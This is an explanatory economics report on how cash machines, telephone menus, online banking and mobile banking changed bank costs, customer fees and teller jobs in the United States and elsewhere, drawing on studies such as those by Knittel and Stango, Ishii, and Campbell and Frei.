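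The average customer would pay about 10% more for an account if their own bank had 50% more machines, and nearly 20% more if competing banks did. Competing banks together had many more machines, so a 50% increase in theirs was a much larger number. When using another bank's machine cost $2.50 in total, an increase in competing banks' machines was worth three quarters of what it would have been worth without fees.

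On average, surcharges alone hurt customers as much as a 9% rise in the price of an account, or $8 to $9 a year. After Knittel and Stango allowed for the faster growth in machines, the loss was 4% to 6%. In counties with more than about 356 people per square mile, the new machines more than made up for the fees. More than 600 of the roughly 900 counties in the study were less crowded than that, so customers in most counties lost, although more people live in the crowded ones. In the later, published version, Knittel and Stango concluded that the extra machines often offset the harm completely.

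The exact figures are uncertain, especially for rural areas. Knittel and Stango analysed sparsely and densely populated counties separately, and their table shows an 18% loss in the sparse ones, but in their introduction they describe the effect there as "essentially zero". They also had to estimate how many machines many of the smaller banks owned, and they left out independent operators' machines. Including those machines would probably have made city customers look better off.

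A more important gap is that they took account prices as given. If surcharges let a bank with many machines charge more for its accounts, its customers could lose even if they never paid a surcharge. Knittel and Stango found some evidence of this in a companion study, which tested whether banks used surcharges to put rivals with fewer machines at a disadvantage. The results were consistent with this strategy among large banks but not small ones, and the large banks seem to have benefited through higher account fees rather than more deposits.

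Ishii (2004), in *Interconnection Pricing and Compatibility in Network Industries*, used a model in which deposit rates could change. Her 2002 data covered 291 combinations of bank and local market in Massachusetts, including the locations of every bank's branches and machines. In the model, customers choose a bank by its interest rate, its distance from home, its machines and the surcharges they would avoid by joining it. Banks set their interest rates and decide how many machines to own.

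Ishii calculated what would happen if nobody could surcharge but the machines stayed where they were. The banks with the largest networks would lose about a third of their market share, even after raising their deposit rates by 7%. Average deposit rates would rise by only about 3%, worth around $2.50 a year on a balance of $5,000, but customers would also stop paying surcharges and would be better off overall. Banks' total profits would fall by 12%. Every six months, banks with large networks would lose $93 million and those with small ones would gain $44 million. The surcharge therefore seems to have moved money from customers to banks and from small networks to large ones.

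But every bank would then want fewer machines. Almost none of the banks in Ishii's data earned enough from machine fees to cover the cost of their machines, which they kept largely to attract depositors. She estimates that Massachusetts already had too many machines, because the average bank's last one was worth only $238 to customers over six months but reduced banks' combined profits by nearly $37,000.

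Ishii inferred the cost of a machine from the number that banks chose to own. Her figure of about $4,165 a month is more than three times the industry estimate that Knittel and Stango used. Even at the lower cost, the last machine would reduce profits by about $14,000. Her result can be consistent with gains for customers in the 1990s, because the first machine in a neighbourhood is worth much more than the tenth. Shareholders bore most of the cost of the excess machines, though depositors probably bore some of it through lower interest.

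### Free withdrawals in the United Kingdom

Nearly all cash machines in the UK belong to a shared network called LINK. When a customer uses another bank's machine, her own bank pays the owner a fee, so most withdrawals are free for her. Some independent operators do charge customers, often in shops and pubs.

When withdrawals are free, a bank that pays roughly 25p each time a customer uses another operator's machine has to recover the money from the deposit spread, other charges or its shareholders. A customer who never uses cash may therefore help to pay for one who withdraws £20 every other day. Under the American system, the person withdrawing cash bears more of the cost. That is arguably fairer between customers, but it is harder on people who live far from their own bank's machines or depend on cash.

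Under the British arrangement, the supply of machines also depends on the fee between banks. LINK began to cut this fee in 2018, and some operators responded by closing machines or starting to charge customers. Falling cash use also contributed, so the cut was probably only part of the reason. Ishii found that customers would probably be worse off than under the American system if a separate company ran all the machines and charged customers at cost.

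### What Americans pay now

Bankrate's *ATM Fees Hit Record High for Third Consecutive Year* (2025) put the average cost of using an out-of-network cash machine at $4.86, made up of a $3.22 surcharge and a $1.64 fee from the customer's own bank. MoneyRates' *Checking Account Fees Survey 2026* (2026), which covers a different set of banks, gives an average of $4.55, down 1.7% from its previous survey. Money Talks News' *Getting Your Own Cash Can Cost $4.86. 6 Ways to Stop Paying* (2026) still used the Bankrate figure in December 2026.

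The record total is less striking after inflation. Fortune (2015) reported an average of $4.52, so the total rose less than 8% in ten years, while US consumer prices rose more than a third. The steep increases came earlier. According to Digital Transactions' *ATM Surcharges Rise Again, but Foreign Fees Ease*, the average surcharge rose 53%, from $1.97 in 2008 to $3.02 in 2018, about three times the rate of inflation.

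Fortune reported that the five largest US banks took $283 million from cash machine fees in the second quarter of 2015. Average out-of-network fees are a poor guide to what a typical customer pays, since many people use only their own bank's machines and some accounts refund the fees. Because the fee is usually the same whatever the amount, it takes a larger share of small withdrawals. A $4.86 fee is about 12% of a $40 withdrawal and 2.4% of a $200 one.

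## Telephone banking and automated phone menus

Cash machines are little help to customers who want to query a charge or report a lost card. For this, they used to phone or visit their branch. In the 1990s large US banks moved these calls to phone centres, where a few hundred staff could serve branches in a dozen states.

### One number for the whole bank

Radecki (1997), in *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, described how banks' call centres worked in the mid-1990s. Customers rang the same toll-free number whichever branch they used, and several banks had stopped giving out their branches' own numbers. An automated menu (IVR) answered first, and callers who needed more help could ask for a person. Most large banks kept their centres open all night. The agents also took loan applications, opened accounts, made sales calls and answered questions from branch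 staff.

Telephone banking grew quickly. Fleet, a New England bank, took 6 million calls in 1991 and 30 million in 1995, or 57 million including customers it gained through mergers. KeyCorp took 39 million calls in 1995 with the equivalent of 609 full-time staff, about enough to run 51 traditional branches with twelve staff each. The bank had 1,300 branches.

Most of KeyCorp's calls cannot have reached a person. *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004* (Batt, Doellgast and Kwon, 2004), a Cornell University survey from mid-2003, found that agents at bank centres dealt with about 79 customers a day. At that rate, 609 people working 240 days a year would handle about 11.5 million calls, less than a third of KeyCorp's total. The other callers either finished their business in the automated menu or hung up.

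A bigger centre had a similar pattern a few years later. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) uses 2001–2003 records from a large US bank with more than a thousand agents. On a typical weekday the bank took 330,000 to 350,000 calls, but only 50,000 to 65,000 callers asked for a person. At the 29 bank centres in the Cornell survey, the menu completed 38% of calls on average, compared with 8% at insurance companies. The 38% is well below the large bank's share, perhaps because small centres count as much as large ones in the average.

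### A forecast for New York

Radecki expected phone centres to let banks close some branches and replace others with small ones inside supermarkets, which needed six staff instead of twelve. Wells Fargo had announced a similar plan for California, going from about 1,000 traditional branches to 250 traditional and 250 supermarket branches. He estimated that if all 166 commercial banks in New York State did something comparable, up to a tenth of their 208,000 jobs could be lost.

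It is not obvious how he arrived at a tenth. He estimated that retail banking staff could fall by half, and that about half the staff at large regional banks worked in retail, which implies a cut of a quarter of all staff at those banks. New York's banks did a lot of business with companies and financial markets, so a smaller share of their staff may have worked in retail, but he does not say so.

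The forecast assumed that banks would halve their number of branches, which turned out to be wrong for the country as a whole. Frei, Harker and Hunter reported in *Retail Banking* that the number of branches was rising in the 1990s and that most customers still used branches. Hannan and Hanweck counted more branches in 2006 than in 1988, and the number of full-time tellers grew after 2000. These are national figures, so New York may have lost more jobs than the rest of the country, but they give little reason to think that phone centres eliminated a tenth of its bank jobs.

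Larry Hunter, a management professor who co-wrote *Retail Banking*, says in Wharton Magazine's *Retail Banking's Hard Sell* that customers like to add ways of reaching the bank and rarely give one up. The same person might ring the phone centre when she feels like talking to someone and visit the branch when she walks past. The bank then pays for the phone centre on top of its branches, and Frei and colleagues say that new channels added significant costs.

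Radecki also predicted that the new phone jobs would mostly go to places that were cheaper than New York City and had enough workers to staff a centre around the clock. This part of the forecast seems to have been more accurate, although the large bank that Ata and Kaşıkaralar studied still ran its centre from New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Massachusetts.

### What callers gained and lost

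The clearest gain for customers was longer hours of service. They could check a balance or report a stolen card on a Sunday night, when their branch was closed.

Most callers who wanted a person got one quickly, at least at the bank studied by Ata and Kaşıkaralar. From July to October 2002, fewer than 3% of them hung up while waiting. Ordinary retail customers would have waited eight or nine minutes on average before giving up, and "Premier" customers about four. The usual queueing model assumes that callers give up at a steady rate, so the share who hang up equals the average wait divided by the average time callers are willing to wait. Under that model, the average wait was about 15 seconds or less, not counting time spent in the menu. The analysis left out waits of more than 15 minutes.

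Transfers were rare there too. Of the callers who reached an agent, 97.4% spoke to only one. But Ata and Kaşıkaralar cite a study of a comparable bank in which some agents transferred 3.8% of their callers and others 36.9% for the same type of call. How often a customer had to explain her problem twice therefore depended a good deal on which agent answered. A low transfer rate can also hide failures, because a call that ends with a wrong answer doesn't count as a transfer.

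Much less is known about the callers who never reached an agent. Many probably preferred the menu, since they could hear a balance in a minute without queuing. But Hunter told Wharton Magazine that some customers "pretend they have a rotary phone", because a caller who cannot press keys has to speak to a person. He also expected banks to push customers towards the phone by charging fees or closing branches, so using it would not always be a free choice.

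### Work in the phone centre

Phone centres paid better than bank counters, as far as the figures can be compared. The typical worker at a bank phone centre earned $30,232 in 2003, according to Batt and colleagues. Bloomberg Law put tellers' starting pay at around $10.87 an hour some time after 2012, or about $22,600 for a full-time year. Comparing typical pay with starting pay overstates the gap. At more than a third of the bank centres, the typical worker had a four-year degree, which presumably explains some of the extra pay.

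Work in bank call centres was tightly controlled. Phone staff spent 85% of their time on the phone or the computer, and their employers monitored them electronically for 46% of it. Calls averaged four and a half minutes. Only 7% of workers had much say over when they took breaks, and 28% over their pace. About 44% were part-time, and a third left each year.

Managers had some choice in how they organised call-centre work. Across all industries, Batt and colleagues found that centres run like production lines lost 45% of their staff a year, against 25% at centres that gave workers more training and discretion. Using data from eight countries, Batt, Nohara and Kwon (2010) found in *Employer Strategies and Wages in New Service Activities* that call centres with heavier monitoring paid less. This does not show that monitoring lowers pay, since employers may monitor low-paid work more closely.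 Hunter described one bank where agents could move up from simple enquiries to researching potential customers and then to calling business clients.

Unions might have won staff a larger share of the saving. The Cornell survey found that unionised centres paid about 18% more than similar non-union centres, but Hunter pointed out that US banks had no unions.

Competition between employers raised pay in some places. Companies opened centres where labour was cheap, others followed, and they began to hire each other's staff. By the late 1990s, Hunter said, starting wages in Tampa and San Antonio had reached $11 or $12 an hour. Some of the savings from closing counters in expensive cities therefore went to workers in cheaper ones, though hardly ever to the tellers who had lost their jobs. Local or state governments had also given 42% of the centres in the survey help such as tax breaks or loans.

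Offshoring was a small part of this at first. *The Globalization of Service Work* (Batt, Holman and Holtgrewe, 2009) describes a survey of 2,500 call centres in 17 countries between 2003 and 2006. Most centres serving American customers were still in the United States, according to *Call Centers Serving U.S. Clients Mostly at Home, Says Study* (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education).

Batt, Doellgast and Kwon (2006) found in *Ownership Status Matters* that Indian agents who served American customers had more years of schooling than agents at US subcontractors, but that employers monitored them more closely and gave them less discretion. Staff turnover at Indian centres was 39% a year, according to TMCnet's *A Model Business*. These figures combine banks with other industries and stop in the mid-2000s, so they cannot show how many bank jobs eventually moved abroad.

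### What a menu call saves the bank

By one estimate, an automated call costs a bank 18% as much as a branch transaction, and a call to an agent costs 94% as much. If that is right, a bank saves little by moving a conversation from the counter to the phone. Nearly all the saving comes from callers who never speak to an agent, so banks have a strong reason to keep callers in the menu.

McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose menu handles more than ten million requests a year, about half of its calls, and saves it around $100 million. That is about $10 a request, which seems high. In 2003, pay and benefits at the bank call centres in the Cornell survey came to roughly $37,500 per worker, or about $2 a call. Supervisors, buildings, equipment and later inflation would explain some of the difference.

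The consultancy McKinsey also compares the cost of the menu with the cost of having agents take all the same calls. But a customer who checks her balance every Friday because it takes a minute would probably not do so if she had to wait for an agent. Customers make some of the ten million requests only because the menu exists, and the bank saves nothing on those.

### Callers who give up or ring again

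Companies usually judge a phone menu by its containment rate, the share of calls that end without the caller reaching a person, whether or not she got what she wanted.

The best official account of the measure's weakness is the USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021). The auditors concluded that the Postal Service overstated its phone line's containment rate by counting callers who hung up in frustration as contained. The reported rate was 78%, against a target of 80%.

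"General inquiries" had the highest rate, at 93%. The phone system put every call in that category until the caller chose another, so anyone who hung up at the first menu would have raised the figure. Calls that needed a specialist often had rates below 5%. The auditors saw transferring these calls as a good sign because the callers were more likely to get help.

Suppose that 1,000 bank customers each have one problem. A call costs the bank $1 if it ends in the menu and $5 if it reaches a person, roughly the ratio in the estimate above. On the first try, 400 customers reach a person, who solves the problem, and the other 600 calls end in the menu. A manager who multiplies 600 by the $4 difference would report a saving of $2,400.

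Now suppose the menu solved only 300 of those 600 problems, while 100 customers gave up and 200 rang again the same day and reached a person.

| What happened after the menu call | Customers | Apparent saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu had solved the problem | 300 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| The customer gave up | 100 | $400 | $400 |
| The customer rang again and reached a person | 200 | $800 | −$200 |
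| Total | 600 | $2,400 | $1,400 |

The bank loses $1 on each customer who calls again, because it pays for both the menu call and the agent. It still saves $1,400, but $400 of that comes from leaving 100 people without help. Of the 1,200 calls, 600 ended in the menu, a containment rate of 50%, but the menu solved the problem for only 30% of customers. The bank saves less if menus mostly solve easy problems. If an agent could have handled each of the 300 solved calls for $3, the bank saves $600 on them instead of $1,200.

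To see any of this, a bank has to link each customer's calls. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) used two banks' records from 1999 to 2003 to build the simulator for *RehearsalBench*, a test of how well AI models can manage simulated bank phone centres. They counted how many customers rang again within 24 hours, both after calls that an agent had answered and after calls where the customer had hung up in the queue. But they could identify the caller in only half of the calls, and a customer who waited two days or went to her branch instead would not be counted.

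No study seems to have isolated the effect of phone menus on banks' prices or profits. This would be hard to do because the menus arrived around the same time as supermarket branches and new branching rules, and large banks adopted them too close together in time to leave a good comparison group.

As a rough estimate using the earlier four-bank model, if every bank saved $1,400 per 1,000 customers, prices would fall by four fifths of that, or $1.12 a customer. If the 300 customers whom the menu failed each lost five minutes, worth $1.67 at $20 an hour, they would be worse off even after the price cut, and 100 of them would still have the problem they rang about.

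## Online banking and the customers who used it more

From the late 1990s, customers could check their balances on their bank's website instead of calling its automated phone menu. Banks had offered home banking since the 1980s, through their own software and a dial-up line, but few people used it. By 2002 the 50 largest US banks all offered internet banking, and 17% of consumers used it, according to figures from the research firm Gartner that Lorin Hitt, Mei Xue and Pei-yu Chen cite in the Marketing Science Institute's *MSI Reports* (2007).

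Banks hoped websites would save them money. Hitt and Frei (2002), in *Do Better Customers Utilize Electronic Distribution Channels?*, cite an estimate by the consultancy Booz Allen that a transaction cost $1.44 at the counter and 4 cents online. But a bank saves the difference only if customers replace counter transactions with online ones. Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, had the records to check whether customers did this.

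### Users and non-users at one bank

Campbell and Frei studied one of the largest US banks, which they call "National Bank" and which had more than 3,000 branches in over 20 states. The bank offered basic online banking for free, and its staff urged customers to enroll whenever they dealt with them. Many customers therefore enrolled but never used the service, and Campbell and Frei used them as a comparison group. They were a better comparison than customers who never enrolled, who dealt with the bank much less.

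Campbell and Frei started with a random sample of 100,000 customers who enrolled during 2006 and kept those with at least six months of records both before and after enrolment. Of these, 40,027 went on to use online banking at least once. The researchers matched each user with the non-user who had looked most similar before enrolling, based on years with the bank, accounts, balances and use of each channel, along with recent changes in most of these. They then compared how the two groups' behaviour changed after enrolment.

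Campbell and Frei also split the users at the median into "active" and "passive" halves. Active users made about ten online transactions a month, and passive users only about 1.4. The active users were already busier customers before enrolling, with 8.4 transactions a month compared with 5.0 for non-users. The groups' behaviour had followed similar trends before enrolment, so comparing the changes afterwards is reasonable. The comparison could still mislead if something else affected customers' behaviour at about the time they enrolled. A customer who has just bought a house, for example, may both start using the website and visit her branch more often. Campbell and Frei allowed for changes in accounts and balances, which should remove part of this problem.

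### Three effects of going online

Campbell and Frei looked for three effects of online banking. Substitution means that customers move transactions from another channel to the website, which lowers the bank's costs. Augmentation means that customers use another channel more after going online. The volume effect is a rise in customers' total number of transactions. Augmentation and the volume effect both raise costs.

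The table shows average monthly transactions for active users, with the change among non-users for comparison.

| Channel | Before | After | Change | Non-users' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1.75 | 2.28 | +0.53 | +0.10 |
| Call-centre agent | 0.31 | 0.35 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Cash machine | 3.41 | 3.54 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| IVR | 2.90 | 1.45 | −1.45 | +0.16 |
| Online | 0 | 9.91 | +9.91 | – |
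| Total | 8.36 | 17.53 | +9.17 | +0.48 |

Calls to the phone menu halved, and total transactions more than doubled. In Campbell and Frei's full estimates, which allow for accounts opened at about the same time, active online use reduced use of the phone menu by 59% and of cash machines by 10%, and increased use of branches by 9% and of agents by 4%.

The website mostly replaced the phone menu because customers used both to look up account information. In June 2006, about 90% of the bank's online transactions were customers checking their balance, history or other account details. At the branches, 86% of transactions were deposits or cashed checks, which customers couldn't do online at the time. The transactions that moved online therefore came mainly from the phone menu, which was already cheap, and most of the activity on the website was new.

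Customers visited branches more often after they began banking online. Campbell and Frei suggest that customers who watch their accounts closely find more to ask about or act on, and take it to a person. Their estimates imply that active online use raised branch transactions by about 16% in the first three months but by only about 5% after ten to twelve months.

### What the extra use cost

National Bank kept its actual costs secret, so Campbell and Frei set the cost of a branch transaction at 1 and expressed the others relative to it. The earlier comparison of menu calls, agent calls and branch visits uses these ratios, and the table applies them to an average month for an active user.

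| Channel | Cost per transaction | Cost before | Change in use | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1.00 | 1.75 | +9% | 1.90 |
| Call-centre agent | 0.94 | 0.29 | +4% | 0.30 |
| Cash machine | 0.31 | 1.06 | −10% | 0.95 |
| IVR | 0.18 | 0.52 | −59% | 0.21 |
| Online | 0.09 | 0 | ten a month | 0.90 |
| Total | | 3.62 | | 4.27 |

The monthly cost to serve an active user rose by about 18%. The cost of the four older channels fell by 0.26, from 3.62 to about 3.36, but ten online transactions at 0.09 each added 0.90. The bank would have broken even if an online transaction had cost about 0.026, or if each customer had made about three a month.

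By Booz Allen's figures, an online transaction cost 2.8% as much as a counter transaction, almost exactly the break-even level. Even if those figures had been right for this bank, active users would have saved it almost nothing.

The 18% is uncertain, partly because the unit costs include a share of equipment and buildings, which cost the same if one more customer logs in. Campbell and Frei point out that the bank's spending changes only if it cuts capacity it no longer needs or adds more. The bank did add capacity in the two years before the study, when online transactions grew by 150% and the cost of running the channel grew by 50%. If 0.09 was the average cost after that growth, each added transaction had cost only about 0.05, which is still nearly twice the break-even level.

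The estimates are also inconsistent. Average total transactions more than doubled, but Campbell and Frei's statistical model estimates a rise of only 28%, which would imply about four online transactions a month, not ten. The raw count seems safer because everybody started with zero online transactions, so counting them requires no model. The next table shows how each figure changes the result.

| Assumption changed | Rise in monthly cost to serve |
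|---|---|
| None (Campbell and Frei's estimate) | 18% |
| Use of the older channels ten to twelve months after enrolment | 15% |
| Each online transaction costs 0.05 | 7% |
| Four online transactions a month | 3% |

Replacing the model's estimates with the raw changes in use moves the result the other way, to a cost increase of more than a quarter. The cost rises in every version. For passive users, the same method gives an increase of about 4%.

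### Fees, interest and profit

Campbell and Frei report that online banking reduced customers' profitability in the short term, but their evidence is weaker than their evidence on transactions. National Bank calculated a customer's profit as interest and fees, less expected loan losses and a standard cost for each product she held. The standard cost did not depend on how often she used the bank, so extra branch visits and log-ins did not affect measured profit. A fall would mostly have to come from lower fees or interest income.

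Average monthly profit rose in all groups after enrolment, from $20.34 to $28.07 for active users, from $23.32 to $28.17 for passive users and from $22.89 to $30.85 for non-users. The differences between these increases were not statistically significant. Campbell and Frei find a fall in profit only after they allow for lasting differences between customers and for each customer's earlier profitability. On that estimate, active users brought in $1.21 a month less than they would have without online banking, and passive users $1.41 less, a loss of about 6% for both. There was no clear effect in the first six months, but the loss had grown to about 11% by the tenth to twelfth month.

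American Banker's *Technology Having A Surprising Effect On Costs* reports an earlier explanation from Dennis Campbell. In a 2005 study of one major US bank, he found that online customers were 35% more profitable than others, but that their profitability dropped by 16% once they became active users. He said they watched their accounts more closely and became better at avoiding fees. A customer who sees on Thursday that Friday's rent will overdraw her account can move money from her savings and avoid the charge. She can also keep her balance just above the minimum for a free account, or move spare money to an account that pays more interest.

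This explanation is plausible, but Campbell and Frei offer it only as a possibility because they did not measure fees and interest separately. Active users made about seven times as many online transactions as passive users, but the estimated loss was about the same for both, which counts against the explanation. If customers cost the bank money by watching their accounts closely, active users should have cost it more, unless checking once a month is enough to avoid most fees.

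Later evidence from Europe gives the explanation little support. In *Are multichannel customers really more valuable?*, Cambra-Fierro, Kamakura and colleagues followed 1,000 of a bank's 3.3 million customers for two years from August 2009. Online use had no significant effect on what the bank earned from a customer in interest margins and fees, though it reduced earnings from customers with large loans. Branch use raised earnings, perhaps because people go to a branch for larger transactions and staff there can sell them other products.

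Where the explanation holds, a customer who avoids a $30 overdraft fee keeps $30 that would have gone to the bank's shareholders. Interest is less clear-cut, because a customer who moves her savings to another bank may gain more or less than her old bank loses.

### Better customers before they went online

A bank that compared its online customers with the rest would have overstated how much profit its website created. In a separate sample that Campbell and Frei took at the end of 2003, online customers brought in an average of $218 a year and offline customers $197. Hitt and Frei had found a similar gap at four banks in 1998, between customers who used home banking software and those who did not. They concluded that most of the gap existed before customers adopted the software, for reasons the banks' data did not capture. Age, income and similar characteristics explained little of the gap,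 as did changes in behaviour after adoption.

Hitt and Frei also doubted that banks could keep much of any saving. Competitors can easily copy a website, and a bank without a dense branch network can use a website to enter a new market. They thought online banking was valuable mainly because it might help a bank keep its most profitable customers.

Xue, Hitt and Chen (2011), in *Determinants and Outcomes of Internet Banking Adoption*, found that customers adopted online banking sooner if they made more transactions, were better at serving themselves, or lived where many others banked online. After adopting it, they opened more accounts and made more transactions, as at National Bank, but they did not become more profitable in the short run.

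In an earlier version of that work, published by the Marketing Science Institute and based on 30,000 customers of a large US bank, Hitt, Xue and Chen did find a drop in profitability, which they thought might reflect the initial cost of opening new accounts. That drop disappeared within six months. At National Bank, the drop became clear only after six months and then grew. These results are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the long-run effect on profit per customer is still uncertain.

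### Did loyalty make up for it?

Online customers were less likely to leave. In Campbell and Frei's 2003 sample, 79% of online customers were still with the bank three years later, compared with 71% of the others. Much of that gap came from other differences between the two groups, such as how many accounts each customer held. After allowing for these, Campbell and Frei estimate that a customer who made ten online transactions a month was about two percentage points more likely to stay for three years.

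Loyal customers might simply be more likely to bank online. To check this, Campbell and Frei used the number of high-speed internet providers in each customer's postal district, which should affect how easily customers can bank online but not how much they like their bank. The estimate hardly changed. The test would fail if districts with more providers also differed in other ways that affect loyalty, and Campbell and Frei adjusted for only some of these, such as the strength of local competition. The result also doesn't show whether customers stayed because they were satisfied or because leaving had become harder.

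Extra loyalty of this size would take a long time to offset a fall in profit per customer. Out of 100 customers, 73 would remain after three years instead of 71, or about 3% more. If each of them brought in 6% less, the bank would still earn about 3% less from the group. At this rate, the additional customers would take nearly seven years to offset a 6% loss and more than twelve years to offset an 11% loss. These estimates leave out the higher cost of serving these customers, which would lengthen the wait, and the expense of replacing customers who leave, which would shorten it.

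Campbell and Frei also found that, across 369 local markets, a rise of 14 percentage points in the share of the bank's accounts linked to online banking went with a gain of about 0.4 points in its share of deposits the following year. As with the Pennsylvania cash machine, deposits gained this way come from neighbouring banks, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the shift.

### Comparing banks with and without websites

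Studies that compare whole banks show better results for shareholders. *How the Internet affects output and performance at community banks* (DeYoung, Lang and Nolle, 2007) compared changes in performance over 1999–2001 at 424 small US banks that had launched banking websites by the late 1990s with changes at 5,175 small banks that had only branches. The banks with websites became more profitable, mainly because they earned more from service charges on deposit accounts.

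This and the idea that online customers avoid fees could both be true, although they seem to conflict. A bank may attract customers who will pay for convenience, or charge for extras such as online bill payment, while its existing customers get better at avoiding penalties. National Bank, which charged nothing for the basic service, may also have had different pricing policies from those of small banks several years earlier. DeYoung and colleagues found that deposits moved from checking accounts to money market accounts, which usually pay more interest, a sign that depositors were managing their money more carefully.

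They also found that average wages rose more at the banks with websites. These banks may have shared some of their extra profit with their staff, or they may have hired more technical staff and fewer clerks. The average wage would rise either way, but a teller would have gained only in the first case.

Hernando and Nieto (2006), in *Is the Internet Delivery Channel Changing Banks' Performance?*, found larger effects in Spain, using half-yearly accounts for 72 commercial banks between 1994 and 2002. Overheads at banks with transactional websites fell significantly after a year and a half. The largest reduction, equal to 1.4% of assets, came after two and a half years, and lower staff costs accounted for a good part of it. After three years, return on assets was about two percentage points higher than at banks without such sites.

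These effects look too large. Banks commonly earn around 1% on their assets, so a two-point gain would roughly triple an ordinary bank's profits. The estimated gain in profit is also bigger than the cost saving that supposedly explains most of it, and Hernando and Nieto found no significant rise in interest margins or brokerage income to account for the difference. All the large Spanish banks had websites by 2002, compared with half of the small ones. Hernando and Nieto tried to correct for this by predicting which banks would adopt websites, partly from their size and whether they were listed on the stock exchange. But size and listing could affect profits directly, so some of the apparent gain may come from the adopters being larger and better run, not from their websites.

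Other results vary. Kagan, Acharya and colleagues (2005), in *Does Internet Banking Affect the Performance of Community Banks?*, report higher earnings and better loan quality. Hernando and Nieto also review earlier American work and a study of Australian credit unions, which found no clear effect on profits, and an Italian study that found a gain. Few customers banked online in the years the early American studies covered, which probably explains some of the difference.

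Neither DeYoung and colleagues nor Hernando and Nieto found that websites replaced branches in these years. If websites supplemented branches, the banks' gains must have come from something other than branch closures, such as higher fees in the American case.

### Who gained, and what one bank can show

At National Bank, customers who went online almost certainly gained in convenience. Suppose a call to the phone menu takes three minutes and a look at the website takes one. At $20 an hour, the two minutes saved are worth 67 cents. An active user replaced about 1.7 menu calls a month, saving time worth $1.13. She also made about eight extra online transactions a month, mostly to look at her account. Each was worth at least one minute of her time but less than three, so she gained between nothing and 67 cents on each. If we take the midpoint, she gained $2.67 from the extra transactions, and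 her total consumer surplus rose by about $3.80 a month, or $46 a year. She also kept whatever she saved in fees.

The bank's shareholders most likely took a small loss in the short term, because the bank spent more on serving these customers and probably earned slightly less from them. Campbell and Frei suggest that customers may have captured the short-term gains. They add that online banking may have been a competitive necessity, in which case the bank would have lost customers to other banks without it. Staff seem to have lost little work to the website, because active users went to the counter more often and the bank had to add call-centre staff to answer questions about the service.

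A comparison of customers within one bank misses any change that reached all of them, such as a higher savings rate, just as a comparison of rival banks can miss a price cut they all made. It also cannot show how rivals responded. Even for this bank, the results describe only people who first enrolled in 2006. About a third of its customers may already have been online by then, and the earliest users could have behaved differently.

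Price evidence from several banks suggests that customers who moved to a bank that was competing for them gained the most financially. Nearly all the Spanish banks with websites offered online customers better interest rates or lower fees, while people who stayed at the counter got the older, worse terms. Hernando and Nieto also cite research on Spanish banks that worked mainly over the internet. As a group, these banks lost money until 2002 because they competed hard for savers, paying high interest and collecting little in fees, so their shareholders were in effect subsidising their depositors.

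DeYoung (2001) found that the first internet-only banks in the US also tended to do worse than new banks with branches, but concluded that the model might be viable for a bank that ran it efficiently. Over a longer period, some savers do seem to have benefited from cheaper delivery. According to *Diverging Paths in Banks Business Models*, US banks that pay high deposit rates have cut their branch numbers by much more than low-rate banks since 2009. The high-rate banks pay savers closer to the market rate, appear to have lower costs and may face stronger competition.

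## Mobile banking, branch closures and the customers left behind

In 2006, National Bank's online customers still had to take a check to a branch to deposit it. With a phone, a customer can instead photograph the check in the bank's app, and the bank collects the money from the image.

Phones also removed other reasons to visit a branch. People began sending money through apps instead of writing checks, and paying by card or phone instead of cash. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) point out in *The Decline of Bank Branching* that electronic payments have also reduced shops' need for a nearby branch to keep the day's takings safe.

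Cash machines had let banks run branches with fewer people, but a bank still had to pay for the rent, a manager and a minimum counter staff, however few customers came in. It could save that money only by closing the branch, which risked losing customers who still needed the counter. That risk fell as customers became able to do more of their banking on their phones.

The number of US bank branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009, according to *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024). By 2023 it had fallen by roughly 20,000. Narayanan and colleagues report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020 alone, when the pandemic kept customers at home.

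Closures have since slowed. ProSight's *Branch numbers stabilize as banks reaffirm the value of community presence* counts 542 closures from January to September, apparently of 2025, the fewest since 2011. Curinos, a consultancy, reports in *How De Novo Branch Expansion Is Reshaping Retail Banking* (2026) that more than 1,000 new branches opened in each of the last three years, and that accounts opened in person hold higher balances a year later. Customers with more money may prefer to open accounts in person, so the higher balances don't show that branches make customers more valuable.

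### Teller jobs and pay since 2010

The United States had about 347,000 tellers in 2024, 43% fewer than at the 2006 peak. The latest official count is 339,200 for 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 600,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 235,000 |
| 2022 | 364,100 | 164,000 |
| 2024 | 347,000 | – |
| 2025 | 339,200 | – |
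| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | – |

The total for 2010 comes from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and the other totals come from the Bureau. Between them, CareerPlanner and New Bearings reproduce the Bureau's figures for 2016, 2022 and 2024. The full-time figures are the ones Oks uses.

Full-time teller jobs halved between 2010 and 2022, while all teller jobs fell by about 39%. The two columns come from different surveys, and together they imply that only 45% of tellers worked full time in 2022, although the Bureau says that most do. New job titles may explain some of the mismatch, and they probably made tellers harder to count in the 1990s too.

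Branch closures account for only about half of the 253,000 teller jobs lost between 2010 and 2024. Banks closed about 22% of their branches, net of openings, which would have removed about 132,000 jobs if the remaining branches had kept the same number of tellers. The other jobs were lost because the remaining branches had fewer tellers. This is a rough calculation, partly because tellers also work at credit unions, whose branches are not in the count.

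The Bureau has underestimated the decline in teller numbers before. Starting from 2016, it expected an 8% fall to 461,000 by 2026, but by 2025 there were already 122,000 fewer tellers than that. It now projects a 13% fall over the ten years to 2035, or about 1.4% a year, although the number fell by 2.3% a year between 2022 and 2025. It expects a fall partly because of mobile check deposit and video kiosks, which let one teller serve customers at several branches. It also expects more capable cash machines to take over more counter work, so the older technology is still reducing demand for tellers.

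Banks can probably make most of these cuts without dismissals. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Counting those who won't be replaced, about 31,000 tellers would leave each year, so banks could make the whole projected cut by not replacing one in seven of them. That would spare current tellers but leave fewer openings for new ones.

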